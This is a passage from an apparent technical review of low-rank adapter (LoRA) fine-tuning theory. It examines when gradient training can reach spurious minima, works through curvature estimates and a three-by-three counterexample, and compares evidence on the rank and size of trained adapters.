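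This extension needs a much stronger curvature condition than the single-matrix theorem. Gradient descent must push each matrix toward its best value wherever the other matrices are within the region. Even a convex loss can violate this. Suppose two layers each have one number to learn, $x$ and $y$, with loss $\frac12x^2 + \frac12y^2 + 0.1xy$ and the best point at zero. At $x = 0.01$ and $y = -1$, the slope in $x$ is $0.01 - 0.1 = -0.09$, so gradient descent pushes $x$ further from zero. Any interaction between the layers causes the same problem. The proof uses the condition only at stationary points, so a weaker version limited to those points could still hold for real networks, but randomly sampling other points wouldn't verify it.

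Another extension drops the assumption that the best update has exactly low rank. Suppose that a matrix of rank $r_\star$ lies within $\delta$ of the best update, with $\delta$ much smaller than $\varepsilon^3$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Then a second-order stationary point is either within $\varepsilon$ of the best update or has

$$\sigma_r \;\geq\; \frac{\alpha\,\varepsilon}{2\beta\sqrt r}$$

as well as roughly the same bounds as before. The cubic requirement is demanding. To place the endpoint within 0.1 of the best update, the low-rank approximation needs an error well below 0.001. This matters because full fine-tuning without a penalty gave updates of nearly full rank in their measurements.

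### Why training should miss them

Kim and colleagues then argue that training "probably won't fail", for two reasons.

Starting from $B = 0$ puts the update at zero, which the theorem separates from the bad minima. It should also be close to the best update, since fine-tuning isn't supposed to change the model much. Weight decay makes this quantitative. The best update must have a penalised loss no higher than that of the zero update, so

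$$f(X_\star) + \lambda\|X_\star\|_* \leq f(0), \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \|X_\star\|_* \leq \frac{f(0)}{\lambda}.$$

The right side is the pretrained model's loss on the new task divided by the penalty. A classifier that guesses between two labels at random has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so the nuclear norm is at most 69 with $\lambda = 0.01$ and at most 6.9 with $\lambda = 0.1$. A pretrained model that does better than guessing gives a tighter bound. The argument is that stochastic gradient descent and Adam start at zero, so they should find small solutions nearby before distant ones.

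Their other reason is that weight decay favours low-rank updates, while a bad minimum must use all $r$ directions. They cite the one-way jumps in deep linear networks and a batch-size bound on rank, neither of which constrains a rank-8 adapter at realistic settings. A simpler reason is that the weight-decay penalty is larger at a high-rank minimum. In the nine-by-nine example, a small penalty adds about $2.2\lambda$ to the loss at the bad minimum and about $\lambda$ at the best update.

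Training from a tiny start also leads to the good minimum in that example. At $X = 0$, the negative gradient of the loss is 1 in the top left corner and 0.275 in each of the other eight diagonal entries. The corner therefore grows much faster, and as it approaches 1, the gradient on the others vanishes. This is the greedy order the argument needs, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it for other losses.

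### Measuring the curvature

Kim and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for RoBERTa-base on SST-2, with $\lambda = 0.01$ and a region of radius 5. They drew 1,000 random updates of limited rank within that region and took the smallest observed value for $\alpha$ and the largest for $\beta$. Because computing second derivatives took a lot of computation, they did this only for the query and value matrices of the last layer. They report results for the value matrix, which had the higher ratio.

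| Rank limit | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\beta/\alpha$ | Smallest $\sigma_r/\sigma_{r_\star}$ at a bad minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0061 | 0.0492 | 8.0 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.0029 | 0.0539 | 18.7 | 0.11 |
| 32 | 0.0002 | 0.0726 | 321 | 0.006 |
| 64 | −0.0445 | 0.3371 | none | no guarantee |

All the measured ratios are above 2, so the special regime doesn't apply, and the argument depends entirely on being able to recognise bad minima. At rank 8 they are easy to recognise, because their weakest direction must be at least a quarter as strong as the $r_\star$-th one. At rank 32 it need only be 0.6% as strong, which would be hard to distinguish from a good update that hasn't quite finished training. At rank 64, $\alpha$ is negative and the theorem gives no constraint.

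These figures are also optimistic. The true $\alpha$ is the minimum over every update in the region and $\beta$ is the maximum, so a sample can only overestimate $\alpha$ and underestimate $\beta$. The error could be large, because the 768-by-768 matrices of rank 8 form a set with 12,224 dimensions. For example, if a loss on a space of that size has curvature 1 in every direction except one, where it is 0.01, the smallest curvature among a thousand random directions would be about 0.999.

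The ratio of at least 33 that Zhang and colleagues measured on another model suggests this problem is real. The 1,000 samples show that $\alpha$ is positive for typical low-rank changes at ranks up to 32, which supports the assumption but does not verify it.

Kim and colleagues see the trend in the table as another advantage of low-rank adapters, since the curvature constants improve as the rank falls. Work on least-squares problems supports both this view and its opposite. *Sharp recovery and landscape guarantees for the nonconvex matrix LASSO* (2026) studies these problems with a nuclear-norm penalty. In its experiments, the loss had no bad minima when the factors had exactly $r_\star$ columns, but had some when the factors had slightly more. Zhang, however, proved that a loss can have bad minima at $r = r_\star$ and none with extra columns.

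The results are compatible because Zhang assumes good curvature in all the directions the wider factors can reach, while the counterexamples in *Sharp recovery and landscape guarantees for the nonconvex matrix LASSO* have it only up to rank $2r_\star$. The falling values of $\alpha$ in the table suggest that the second situation is more relevant to real adapters.

### Five starting points

To see whether bad minima exist in practice, Kim and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on SST-2 from five initializations, with $\lambda = 0.01$. One was the standard initialization, and the other four drew both factors from normal distributions so that the update began away from zero.

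The paper writes these as $\mathcal N(0, \frac15)$ and so on. The second number is a variance in the usual notation, but software often takes a standard deviation, so the table gives the starting size of each 768-by-768 update under both readings.

| Entries of $A$ | Entries of $B$ | Size of $X$ at the start (variance) | Size of $X$ at the start (standard deviation) | Where training ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
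| uniform, standard start | 0 | 0 | 0 | global minimum |
| $\mathcal N(0, \frac1{30})$ | $\mathcal N(0, \frac1{30})$ | 72 | 2.4 | global minimum |
| $\mathcal N(0, \frac1{10})$ | $\mathcal N(0, \frac1{10})$ | 217 | 22 | global minimum |
| $\mathcal N(-\frac1{10}, \frac1{20})$ | $\mathcal N(\frac1{10}, \frac1{20})$ | 142 | 64 | global minimum |
| $\mathcal N(0, \frac15)$ | $\mathcal N(0, \frac15)$ | 434 | 87 | bad minimum |

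The last column follows Kim and colleagues' description. Only the run with the largest initialization ended with high rank, a large norm and poor test accuracy. Kim and colleagues conclude that bad minima exist for adapters, that these minima look the way the theorem predicts, and that standard training avoids them.

The four successes are more informative. Even on the smaller reading, two of the random starts put the update at more than four times the radius of 5 within which Kim and colleagues measured the curvature, and training still recovered. This makes it less plausible that bad minima are common near zero.

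The failed run is weaker evidence for the theorem. With both factors random and this large, all eight singular values of the update begin nearly equal, at about 31 or 154 depending on the reading. The run started high-rank and large, so it may have ended that way because training didn't move it far enough. This initialization also adds random noise to every frozen weight, with a standard deviation of 0.11 or 0.57, so the model no longer begins with what it learned in pretraining. That alone could explain the poor accuracy. Curves of loss, accuracy, rank and norm also can't show whether the run reached a spurious minimum or a plateau or saddle that training would eventually leave.

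## Can training that starts at zero still reach a bad minimum?

The theorem by Kim and colleagues describes the points where adapter training can stop, but not the path it takes from the zero update. An informal argument is that training should find the best update first because it starts at zero and bad minima lie away from zero. In their conference talk, Kim and colleagues say on one slide that training "likely converges" to the best update, and on another that they have proved LoRA finds a low-rank update whenever one exists. The theorem doesn't prove this stronger claim, and a three-by-three matrix gives a counterexample.

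### How far from zero the bad minima must be

Kim and colleagues' lower bound on the norm of a bad minimum is its minimum distance from the best update $X_\star$, minus the norm of $X_\star$, so the bound can be negative. In the earlier example with three singular values of 1 and five of 0.3, a bad minimum must be at least 1.63 from the best update. If the best update also has three singular values of 1, its Frobenius norm is 1.73 and the lower bound is $1.63 - 1.73 = -0.10$, which rules out no bad minimum because norms are never negative.

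A neighbourhood of zero without bad minima does exist, as the previous section showed, and the same proof also limits how far a bad minimum can be from the best update. Recall that $Z$, the part of the data loss's pull that exceeds the decay, has no singular value above $\beta\sigma_r$ and satisfies $\langle X - X_\star, Z\rangle \geq \alpha\|X-X_\star\|_F^2$. The matrix $X - X_\star$ has rank at most $r + r_\star$, so its nuclear norm is at most $\sqrt{r+r_\star}$ times its Frobenius norm. Therefore

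$$\alpha\|X-X_\star\|_F^2 \;\leq\; \beta\sigma_r\,\|X-X_\star\|_* \;\leq\; \beta\sigma_r\sqrt{r+r_\star}\;\|X-X_\star\|_F,$$

and dividing by $\alpha\|X-X_\star\|_F$ gives

$$\|X-X_\star\|_F \;\leq\; \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,\sigma_r\sqrt{r+r_\star}.$$

The theorem gives a lower bound on the distance between a bad minimum and the best update, and this inequality gives an upper bound. Together they exclude more than either does alone. For an adapter with three singular values of 1 and five of 0.25, the theorem requires a distance of at least 10.0, while the inequality allows at most 6.7, so no such bad minimum exists.

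The weakest of $r$ singular values is at most $\|X\|_F/\sqrt r$. Substituting this, and using the fact that $\|X - X_\star\|_F$ is at least $\|X_\star\|_F - \|X\|_F$, gives

$$\|X\|_F \;\geq\; \frac{c}{1+c}\,\|X_\star\|_F, \qquad c = \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{r}{r+r_\star}}.$$

The ball of this radius around zero contains no bad minima, as long as it lies inside the region where the curvature assumptions hold. The bound from the previous section gives a larger ball, because it uses the fact that $Z$ is perpendicular to $X$. The radii for 8 columns and a best update of rank one are as follows.

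| Curvature ratio $\beta/\alpha$ | Radius from the formula above | Radius from the previous section's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% of $\|X_\star\|_F$ | 44% |
| 8 | 11% | 22% |
| 33 | 3% | 7% |

Training has to leave the protected ball to reach the best update. At the ratio that Kim and colleagues measured, at least 78% of the distance from zero to the best update is outside the ball. The ball rules out a failure right at the start, but a bad minimum can still lie between its edge and the best update, or off to one side.

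Even this ball depends on the assumption that $\alpha$ is positive. Without it, a bad minimum can lie exactly at zero, as in the construction from *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape*. If the data loss is flat there, training from the standard initialization ends at that minimum.

### A three-by-three example

The following loss is a made-up example, small enough to check by hand. It satisfies the assumptions of the theorem, and for one choice of its coefficients a tiny start leads to a bad minimum. Let $X$ be a three-by-three matrix, let the adapter have two columns, and set weight decay to zero. The loss is

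$$f(X) = (x_{11}-1)^2 + \gamma\,(x_{11}-1)(x_{22}+x_{33}) + p\,S + q\,T,$$

where $S$ is the sum of the squares of the four entries in the lower-right two-by-two block, and $T$ is the sum of the squares of $x_{12}$, $x_{13}$, $x_{21}$ and $x_{31}$. Call $x_{11}$ the corner. The term with $\gamma$ couples the corner to the block. While the corner is below 1, raising $x_{22}$ or $x_{33}$ lowers the loss, so the block acts as a partial substitute for the correct change.

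When $\gamma^2 < 2p$, the loss is convex and is zero only at $X_\star = \mathrm{diag}(1,0,0)$, which has rank one and norm one. The adapter therefore has one more column than necessary.

| | Weak coupling | Strong coupling |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$, $p$, $q$ | 1, 1, 2 | 3, 5, 1 |
| Bad minimum | $\mathrm{diag}(0,\,0.5,\,0.5)$ | $\mathrm{diag}(0,\,0.3,\,0.3)$ |
| Loss there | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.71 | 0.42 |
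| Nuclear norm | 1 | 0.6 |
| Negative gradient at zero | $\mathrm{diag}(2,1,1)$ | $\mathrm{diag}(2,3,3)$ |
| $\beta/\alpha$ | 6.8 | 65 |
| Where a tiny start ends | best update | bad minimum |

Under weak coupling, if the corner and the four entries in $T$ stay at zero, the loss is $1 - (x_{22}+x_{33}) + S$. It is smallest at $x_{22}=x_{33}=0.5$, where it equals 0.5. The slope of the loss in $x_{11}$ there is $-2 + 1 = -1$, so a full fine-tuning run would raise the corner and escape the bad minimum.

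In a rank-two matrix, the corner entry $x_{11}$ can't be raised without also changing the entries next to it. Let $u = (x_{12},x_{13})$ and $v = (x_{21},x_{31})$ be those entries, and let $M$ be the lower-right block. Near the bad minimum $M$ is invertible, so rank two forces $x_{11} = u^{\mathsf T}M^{-1}v$. Since $M \approx \frac12 I$, the corner is about $2\,u^{\mathsf T}v$, which is at most $\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2$. Raising the corner lowers the loss by at most about $\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2$, but the entries in $u$ and $v$ increase it by $2(\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2)$. Every small move of this kind raises the loss, so the point is a true local minimum.

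The same steps work for strong coupling. With the corner at zero, the loss is $1 - 3(x_{22}+x_{33}) + 5S$, which is smallest at $x_{22}=x_{33}=0.3$, where it equals $1 - 1.8 + 0.9 = 0.1$. The slope in the corner is $-2+1.8 = -0.2$, and the corner is now $u^{\mathsf T}v/0.3$. Nonzero $u$ and $v$ therefore lower the loss through the corner by at most a third of $\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2$, but they also raise it by $\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2$.

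Neither bad minimum contradicts the theorem. Under the theorem, the weakest singular value of a bad minimum must be more than $2\alpha/\beta$ times the strongest. This ratio is 0.29 for weak coupling and 0.03 for strong coupling, and both minima meet the condition because their two singular values are equal. The squared distance from a bad minimum to the best update must be at least 0.35 for weak coupling and 0.09 for strong coupling, and the actual distances squared are 1.5 and 1.18. The lower bounds on the size of a bad minimum are $-0.41$ and $-0.70$, which any size satisfies.

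Both bad minima are high-rank in the theorem's sense because they use every column, but neither is large. With strong coupling, the bad minimum is smaller than the best update in every norm. Its largest singular value is 0.3, compared with 1 for the best update, and its nuclear norm is 0.6, also compared with 1.

### Which minimum a tiny start finds

Under greedy low-rank learning, an adapter initialized near zero grows first along the strongest directions of the negative gradient at zero. When coupling is weak, the corner is strongest, with strength 2 against the block's 1. Suppose the starting products in the corner and the block are all about $10^{-6}$. By the time the corner reaches 0.1, the block has grown only to about 0.0003. As the corner approaches 1, the gradient on the block vanishes and training ends at the best update, as Kim and colleagues expect. The loss has a bad minimum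 closer to zero than the best update is, but training from this start avoids it.

With strong coupling, the block has strength 3 and the corner has strength 2. From the same start, the block reaches 0.03, a tenth of its final size, when the corner is still at about 0.001. The adapter's two columns fill the block's two directions. Once the block has settled at 0.3, the pull on the corner has dropped from 2 to 0.2, which is too weak to offset the off-diagonal entries that a rank-two matrix would need. The corner shrinks back to zero and training ends at the bad minimum. This argument covers starts with a tiny random factor $A$. If $A$ has ordinary size, the outcome also depends on which directions $A$ contains.

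The strong-coupling run would look successful to an observer who didn't know that the target has rank one. The loss falls by 90%, and the update is modest in size. The one warning sign is that both columns are in use, but a good adapter for a rank-two target would also use both.

Weight decay doesn't help either. To first order, a penalty of $\lambda$ adds $0.6\lambda$ to the loss at the bad minimum and $\lambda$ at the best update, so it slightly favours the bad minimum. It also gives the best update two small extra singular values of $\lambda/2$, so its rank is no longer exactly one, as assumed. Adding $\frac12\lambda(x_{22}+x_{33})$ to the loss makes the rank exactly one again, and the bad minimum remains for small $\lambda$.

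The example works because early training follows the gradient at zero, which need not point to the best update. *LoRA-One*, by Zhang, Liu and Chen, proves that gradient descent aligns adapters with particular singular subspaces of the first full fine-tuning gradient, and uses this result to start the adapter in those subspaces. On the strong-coupling loss, a rank-two adapter that starts in the two leading directions of that gradient lies entirely in the block, so the corner receives no gradient and training goes straight to the bad minimum.

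### How unusual such a loss would have to be

One objection to the strong-coupling loss is that it is badly conditioned, but much of this comes from the choice of coefficients. Its curvature ratio is 65 by Kim and colleagues' definition and 70 if we count all directions, while they measured 8. With $\gamma = 3$, $p = 10$ and $q = 5$, the ratio is only 20. The block still grows faster than the corner, by 3 to 2, and the bad minimum is at $\mathrm{diag}(0, 0.15, 0.15)$ with a loss of 0.55.

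We can also ask how low the ratio can go. Extend the example to an adapter with $r$ columns and a block of side $r$. The block outpaces the corner at zero exactly when $\gamma > 2$. Choosing $p$ and $q$ to make the loss as round as possible, the ratio must then be above

$$2r + 1 + 2\sqrt{r(r+1)},$$

which is 9.9 for two columns and 34 for eight. So for eight columns, this family of losses has three ranges. Below a ratio of about 6.7, Zhang's exact threshold for rank-one targets rules out bad minima altogether. From there to 34, bad minima can exist but a tiny start goes to the best update. Above 34, a tiny start can go to the wrong place.

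Kim and colleagues' figure of 8 is near the bottom of the middle range, which supports their conclusion. However, it is a sampled estimate, which could be too low but not too high. It also comes from a single task, and Zhang and colleagues show that the curvature depends on the fine-tuning data. The number 34 is specific to this family of losses, and with some other loss, training from a tiny start could reach a bad minimum at a lower ratio.

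The stronger reply is that real losses may lack this kind of coupling. The trap requires several directions that each look better than the correct one at zero, together achieve most of the loss reduction it would give, and fill every column of the adapter. A fine-tuning task with several superficial cues and one reliable one might meet these conditions, but nobody seems to have looked for such a case. One test would be to compare the leading directions of the full gradient at zero with the update that full fine-tuning finds. The gradient-based starts described earlier give indirect evidence that the trap is uncommon, since they usually improve on the standard start and would do harm if the gradient at zero often pointed the wrong way.

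Xu and colleagues write that it is unclear in general whether gradient flow on their two-layer linear model reaches a global optimum or gets trapped. They prove that it reaches one when the required change has rank one and uses singular vectors that the pretrained weights already have. In that case the gradient at zero also has rank one in each layer and points exactly at the required change, so no competing direction could grow first.

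The 2026 survey by Li and colleagues gives another positive result, for a model problem with one adapted layer. ScaledGD, a variant of gradient descent that rescales each factor's gradient, starts from small random values and brings the loss below $\epsilon$ in a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

Kim and colleagues leave a more rigorous analysis of the bias from weight decay and zero initialization to future work. The example shows that such an analysis needs an assumption about the gradient at zero, because assumptions about curvature and the rank of the best update are not enough.

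### What starting at zero does guarantee

Some bad minima really are out of reach from the standard start. Gradient flow never increases the penalised loss, and neither does full-batch gradient descent with small enough steps. The penalised loss at the start is $f(0) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|A_0\|_F^2$, where $A_0$ is the random starting factor. At any endpoint it is at least $f(X)+\lambda\|X\|_*$. If the data loss is never negative, it follows that

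$$\|X\|_* \;\leq\; \frac{f(0)}{\lambda} + \tfrac12\|A_0\|_F^2.$$

A two-label classifier that starts at chance has $f(0) \approx 0.69$. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and the starting range that Kim and colleagues list for their rank-8 adapters, $\|A_0\|_F^2$ is about 40 and the bound is about 89. With the library's default initialization, the bound is about 70. Stochastic gradients and Adam can temporarily raise the loss, so the bound is only a guide for them.

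The same argument excludes every bad minimum whose penalised loss is higher than the starting value. Starting from a good pretrained model therefore helps, because a lower $f(0)$ leaves fewer bad minima. The argument doesn't exclude the bad minima in the three-by-three example, where the loss starts at 1 and the bad minima have losses of 0.5 and 0.1. A nuclear norm of up to 89 also allows solutions far outside the region where Kim and colleagues measured the curvature, which has a radius of only 5 in Frobenius norm.

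### What the failed start can show

The main experimental evidence that starting at zero matters is a comparison of five starts on SST-2, in which the zero start and three of the four random non-zero starts succeeded. Training therefore didn't need a zero start to succeed, although Kim and colleagues conclude that zero initialization can avoid bad minima and say in their talk that random non-zero starts lead to spurious ones. The result suggests that the loss is benign over a wide area, but it doesn't show a bias toward small updates.

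The failed run also started at a point that training from zero would never visit. Even if we read the paper's notation in the way that gives the smaller value, the initial update has a nuclear norm of about 250. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the penalty alone is then about 2.5, more than three times the loss of a classifier that guesses, so setting the update to zero would have lowered the penalised loss. If the run ended with an update of roughly that size, the bound above implies that training from the standard start couldn't have reached that endpoint. Such an endpoint would show that bad points exist far from zero, but not that training from zero avoids the bad minima it could reach, which are the ones in dispute.

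The endpoint may not have been a minimum, because the published curves don't show whether the run had settled or was still moving slowly. Slow movement is quite likely, since at the learning rate of 0.005 that Kim and colleagues used for full fine-tuning, a decay of 0.01 takes about 14,000 steps to halve a weight that gets no other gradient. Under those settings, a run that starts with large, high-rank factors will keep them for a long time, whether or not a minimum is nearby.

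With weight decay, every stationary point of the adapter loss has $A^{\mathsf T}A = B^{\mathsf T}B$, which suggests an easy test. If the two matrices differ by much when computed from the final factors, training hasn't reached a stationary point. If they agree, the next steps would be to measure the gradient and look for a direction of negative curvature, or to add a little noise to the weights and resume training. If the run then improves, it was at a saddle or on a plateau.

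The label "global minimum" for the four successful runs has the same problem. Nobody can directly certify a global minimum for a neural network, but Kim and colleagues also optimised the full matrices under a nuclear-norm penalty. If an adapter's penalised loss matched the loss from that run, it would be good evidence that the adapter had found the best update, or at least one as good.

The sample is also small. Kim and colleagues dropped CIFAR-100, so they report only one task, with one curve for each start. A single success from the standard start is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to 95%. The rate is probably much lower, because people train adapters all the time and usually get good models, but this experiment adds little to that evidence.

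### Looking for other trapped adapters

The failed run appears to be the only one that the theoretical papers present as reaching a spurious minimum. Bad outcomes reported in adapter training usually have other possible causes, which take some care to separate.

The clearest evidence that training avoids bad minima comes from runs in which the training loss reaches zero. Li and colleagues note in their survey that this often happens when people apply LoRA to models with 7 billion parameters on the GLUE language-understanding tasks. Cross-entropy can't be negative, so a run that reaches zero has found a global minimum of the data loss, even if the landscape has bad minima elsewhere. This evidence is only available when the adapter can fit every training example. On a large or noisy dataset the best possible loss is above zero and unknown, so a run that stops at 0.3 could be at the best value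 or well above it.

When the best loss is unknown, full fine-tuning is the natural reference. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* makes this comparison on three GLUE tasks with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The experiment trained and froze the classification head, then adapted the query matrix of a single attention head in layers 7 and 8. The paper estimates a threshold rank from the model's activations. Adapters with ranks below the threshold had worse loss curves. The curves for ranks at or above it nearly overlapped and came close to the loss of full fine-tuning.

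With many training examples, this is only weak evidence that wide adapters avoid bad minima, because the estimated threshold is 128, the full output dimension of one head. An adapter of rank 128 can represent any update to that matrix, so its rank doesn't restrict it. Factorisation by itself adds no bad minima, and those in the examples so far all come from the rank restriction, so runs at rank 128 had little chance to show one. The runs with fewer examples, where the threshold is below 128, are more informative. At ranks below the threshold, the higher loss could come from a bad minimum, slow training, or an adapter too narrow to hold the best update, and we can't distinguish these from the loss curves.

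A badly chosen start can also make training fail without reaching any minimum. Xu and colleagues give examples in matrix factorisation where adapters that start from the singular vectors of the pretrained weights, as several published methods do, can't learn the new task. They attribute this to the starting point ignoring the fine-tuning data. The three-by-three example shows one way this can happen. If both factors have exact zeros in the row needed for a direction, the gradient in that direction stays zero, however much the loss would fall along it. The extreme case is to set both factors to zero, which *Stable-LoRA* (2026) describes as a saddle point where training halts.

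A tiny amount of noise would free an adapter from either of these saddles, but not from the bad minimum in the strong-coupling example. An experiment could distinguish these cases by restarting poor runs with added noise and, separately, with one extra column. The extra column removes the trap in the three-by-three example because it can raise the corner without changing the off-diagonal entries. If neither change improves the loss, the adapter has probably reached the best update, or the trap comes from the network's own non-convexity rather than the low rank.

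## Are trained adapters low-rank and small, and does that help?

If adapter training favours small, low-rank updates, then adapters trained on real models should be small and low-rank. They do use few directions, at least by one common measure. The evidence that they are small is weaker, and there is some evidence against it, since adapters can change a few directions of a weight matrix much more than full fine-tuning does.

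### How many directions a trained adapter uses

Lion, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PoLAR*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on eight commonsense-reasoning tasks with adapters of rank 4 to 32. The stable rank of the updates rarely exceeded 2 and showed no clear trend as the adapter rank increased. In one layer of a rank-32 adapter it was 1.06. The rank-16 adapters that Hu and colleagues released for another language model, DeBERTa-XXL, had similarly low stable ranks, with a median across layers between 1.3 and 1.4 on most tasks.

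A stable rank of 1.06 means that the strongest direction holds 94% of the update's squared Frobenius norm. Almost every row of the update is then a multiple of one vector, so the adapter moves the weights of nearly all the layer's neurons in the same direction or the opposite one.

Stable rank gives little weight to weak directions, though. Suppose a rank-32 adapter has one singular value of 1 and 31 singular values of 0.1. Its stable rank is 1.31, although the weak directions together hold 24% of the squared norm. Another measure, effective rank, divides the singular values by their sum and takes the exponential of the entropy of the results. It is about 23 for this adapter. So papers can report very different ranks for similar updates, and a low stable rank doesn't mean that one could cut the adapter down to a single direction.

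Stable rank also limits how strong an adapter's weakest direction can be, and the theorem by Kim and colleagues requires that direction to exceed a threshold at a bad minimum. In a rank-16 update with stable rank 1.35, the weakest singular value is at most 15% of the strongest. If the best update has rank one, Kim and colleagues' curvature measurements put the threshold at 11% for rank 16, so the limit doesn't rule out a bad minimum. For the layer with stable rank 1.06, the limit is 4.4% and the threshold at rank 32 is 0.6%, which doesn't rule one out either. The actual weakest values are probably far below these limits, but confirming that would require computing them, and the thresholds come from a different model.

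In the transformer block that Lion and colleagues plotted, the stable rank of the LoRA updates also stayed close to its early value throughout training. Greedy low-rank learning would make it rise in steps as new directions join. A flat value near 1 could mean that training never got past the first direction, or that one direction dominated the gradient from start to finish.

### How large the update is

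In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. After LoRA training, some of the ten strongest singular vectors were "intruder dimensions", meaning that their cosine similarity with every pretrained singular vector was below a chosen threshold. Adapters produced intruder dimensions in RoBERTa-base at ranks up to 16 and in Llama-2-7B at ranks up to 256. An adapter of rank 2,048 trained on mathematics produced none, and full fine-tuning almost never produced any.

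Intruder dimensions give indirect evidence about the size of the update. A random unit vector $v$ with 768 entries typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.04 with any one pretrained singular vector. If we add $\lambda vv^{\mathsf T}$ to the frozen matrix, $v$ becomes the strongest singular direction only when $\lambda$ exceeds the frozen matrix's largest singular value. An intruder among the top ten therefore usually means that the update's largest singular value is comparable to the top ten of the frozen weights. An update can be this large in the directions it uses and still have a small Frobenius norm relative to the frozen matrix, which has hundreds of other singular values.

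The training settings partly explain this. On RoBERTa-base, Shuttleworth and colleagues used Adam with a learning rate of 0.00001 for full fine-tuning and, for rank-8 adapters, a learning rate of 0.00015 with a scaling constant of 2. Adam's first step moves each weight by about the learning rate, so full fine-tuning changes a 768-by-768 matrix by 0.0077 in Frobenius norm. With the library's default initialization, the adapter's first change has norm 0.0136, about 1.8 times as much, and has rank at most 8.

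Updates also grow with training. For rank-8 adapters on MNLI, higher learning rates produced more intruder dimensions, and their number kept rising over the epochs even when test accuracy did not. More training data also increased the number at rank 8, but at rank 1 it levelled off. Five random seeds gave nearly the same counts.

None of these runs used weight decay, so the intruder dimensions appeared without the penalty that is supposed to make adapters low-rank and small.

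### What the scaling factor changes

The scaling constant $\kappa$ in $X = \kappa AB^{\mathsf T}$ is usually $\alpha/r$, where $\alpha$ is the library's alpha setting, not the curvature constant of earlier sections. The first step changes only $B$. Under gradient descent, the gradient for $B$ has one factor of $\kappa$ and the product contributes another, so the loss drops by an amount proportional to $\kappa^2 r$. Adam's rescaling removes one factor, so the drop is proportional to $\kappa r$. With $\kappa = \alpha/r$, wide adapters therefore start more slowly than narrow ones under gradient descent but at the same speed under Adam.

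Kalajdzievski (2023), in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, argued that $\kappa$ should be $\alpha/\sqrt r$, which keeps $\kappa^2 r$ constant. He proved that any other dependence on rank makes learning either unstable or vanishingly slow as $r$ grows. He then trained Llama 2 on 20,000 instruction-following examples with ranks from 4 to 2,048. With $\alpha/r$, all ranks reached a similar loss, though some of the larger ones did slightly worse. With $\alpha/\sqrt r$, higher ranks reached a lower loss. No learning rate he tried let the ordinary rank-4 adapter match the high-rank adapters scaled by $\alpha/\sqrt r$, so the extra columns helped.

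That sweep covered only rank 4, so the wide adapters with $\alpha/r$ may have needed a higher learning rate. The optimiser was AdamW, and under Adam the change from $\alpha/r$ to $\alpha/\sqrt r$ makes the first-step gain $\sqrt r$ times larger, or about 45 times at rank 2,048. Thinking Machines kept $\alpha/r$ and chose the best learning rate separately for each rank. The curves for different ranks were nearly identical early in training, but higher ranks did help once training ran long enough to use up the capacity of the lower ones. Kalajdzievski's flat results therefore look more like slow training than a limit on what wide adapters can learn with the usual scaling.

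Thinking Machines also showed that, under Adam, the four settings involved reduce to two combinations:

- $\alpha$ times the starting size of $A$ times the learning rate of $B$, which sets how fast the loss falls at first;
- the starting size of $A$ divided by its learning rate, which sets how many steps it takes to change $A$ substantially.

The second combination may explain a large effect of scaling on rank. For adapters of rank 768 on MNLI, Shuttleworth and colleagues found an effective rank above 100 with $\alpha = 2r$ but below 50 with $\alpha = 8$. They held the product of $\alpha$ and the learning rate at 0.0024 as they varied the rank. If they kept that rule in both settings, the learning rate was about 0.0000016 with $\alpha = 2r$ and 0.0003 with $\alpha = 8$. A typical entry of $A$ starts at about 0.02, so changing it by its own size would take roughly 13,000 steps in the same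 direction at the lower rate and 70 at the higher. With $\alpha = 2r$, the adapter would therefore spend a long time fitting $B$ to nearly fixed random features, which spreads the update over many directions, whereas with $\alpha = 8$, $A$ could turn quickly toward the strongest ones.

Another of their experiments fits this account. When they gave $A$ equal singular values and trained only $B$, they found far fewer intruder dimensions than in normal LoRA training.

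### Where the low rank comes from

Full fine-tuning has produced high-rank updates, which it would not do if the task required a low-rank one. On MNLI, the fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-base updates had an effective rank above 400. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes et al., 2024) reports that fully fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics produced updates with ranks 10 to 100 times higher than typical adapter ranks, and that the rank grew during training.

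The task may not need these high ranks, either. With $\alpha = 2r$, a rank-one adapter reached 86.8% accuracy on MNLI, compared with 87.5% for full fine-tuning, so most of the 400 directions in the full update evidently contributed little to accuracy. Kim and colleagues' runs on SST-2 also suggest that much of the rank is unnecessary, since the nuclear-norm penalty removed most of it without hurting test accuracy. Some of the extra directions could be a by-product of Adam, which moves every weight by a similar amount and so spreads gradient noise across the whole matrix. A direct test would be to keep only the strongest $r$ directions of a full fine-tuning update and measure the loss again.

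Some concentration is common in neural network training. The image classifiers that Balzano and colleagues plotted had it in a late layer, and earlier work they cite suggests that deeper layers tend to have more low-rank structure. The choice of layer and measure probably partly explains the difference between those classifiers and the effective ranks above 400 in RoBERTa.

Lion and colleagues tested whether LoRA's factorisation leaves some of its allowed rank unused. Their method, PoLAR, writes the update as $X = U\Theta V^{\mathsf T}$, where $U$ and $V$ have perpendicular columns of length one and $\Theta$ is a free $r \times r$ matrix that starts at zero. A penalty keeps these columns close to perpendicular during training. In the layer where LoRA's stable rank was 1.06, PoLAR's was 5.49. PoLAR's stable rank also rose during training and with the adapter rank, so the data did not force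 the updates to be nearly rank one.

The theory behind PoLAR gives one reason why LoRA might leave its rank unused. For symmetric matrix factorisation with spare columns, Lion and colleagues cite a result that gradient descent needs at least on the order of $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ steps to reach a loss of $\epsilon$. This fits the slow decay of singular values in directions where the target is zero, which leaves a loss of about $1/(8t^2)$ at time $t$. They prove that PoLAR needs a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

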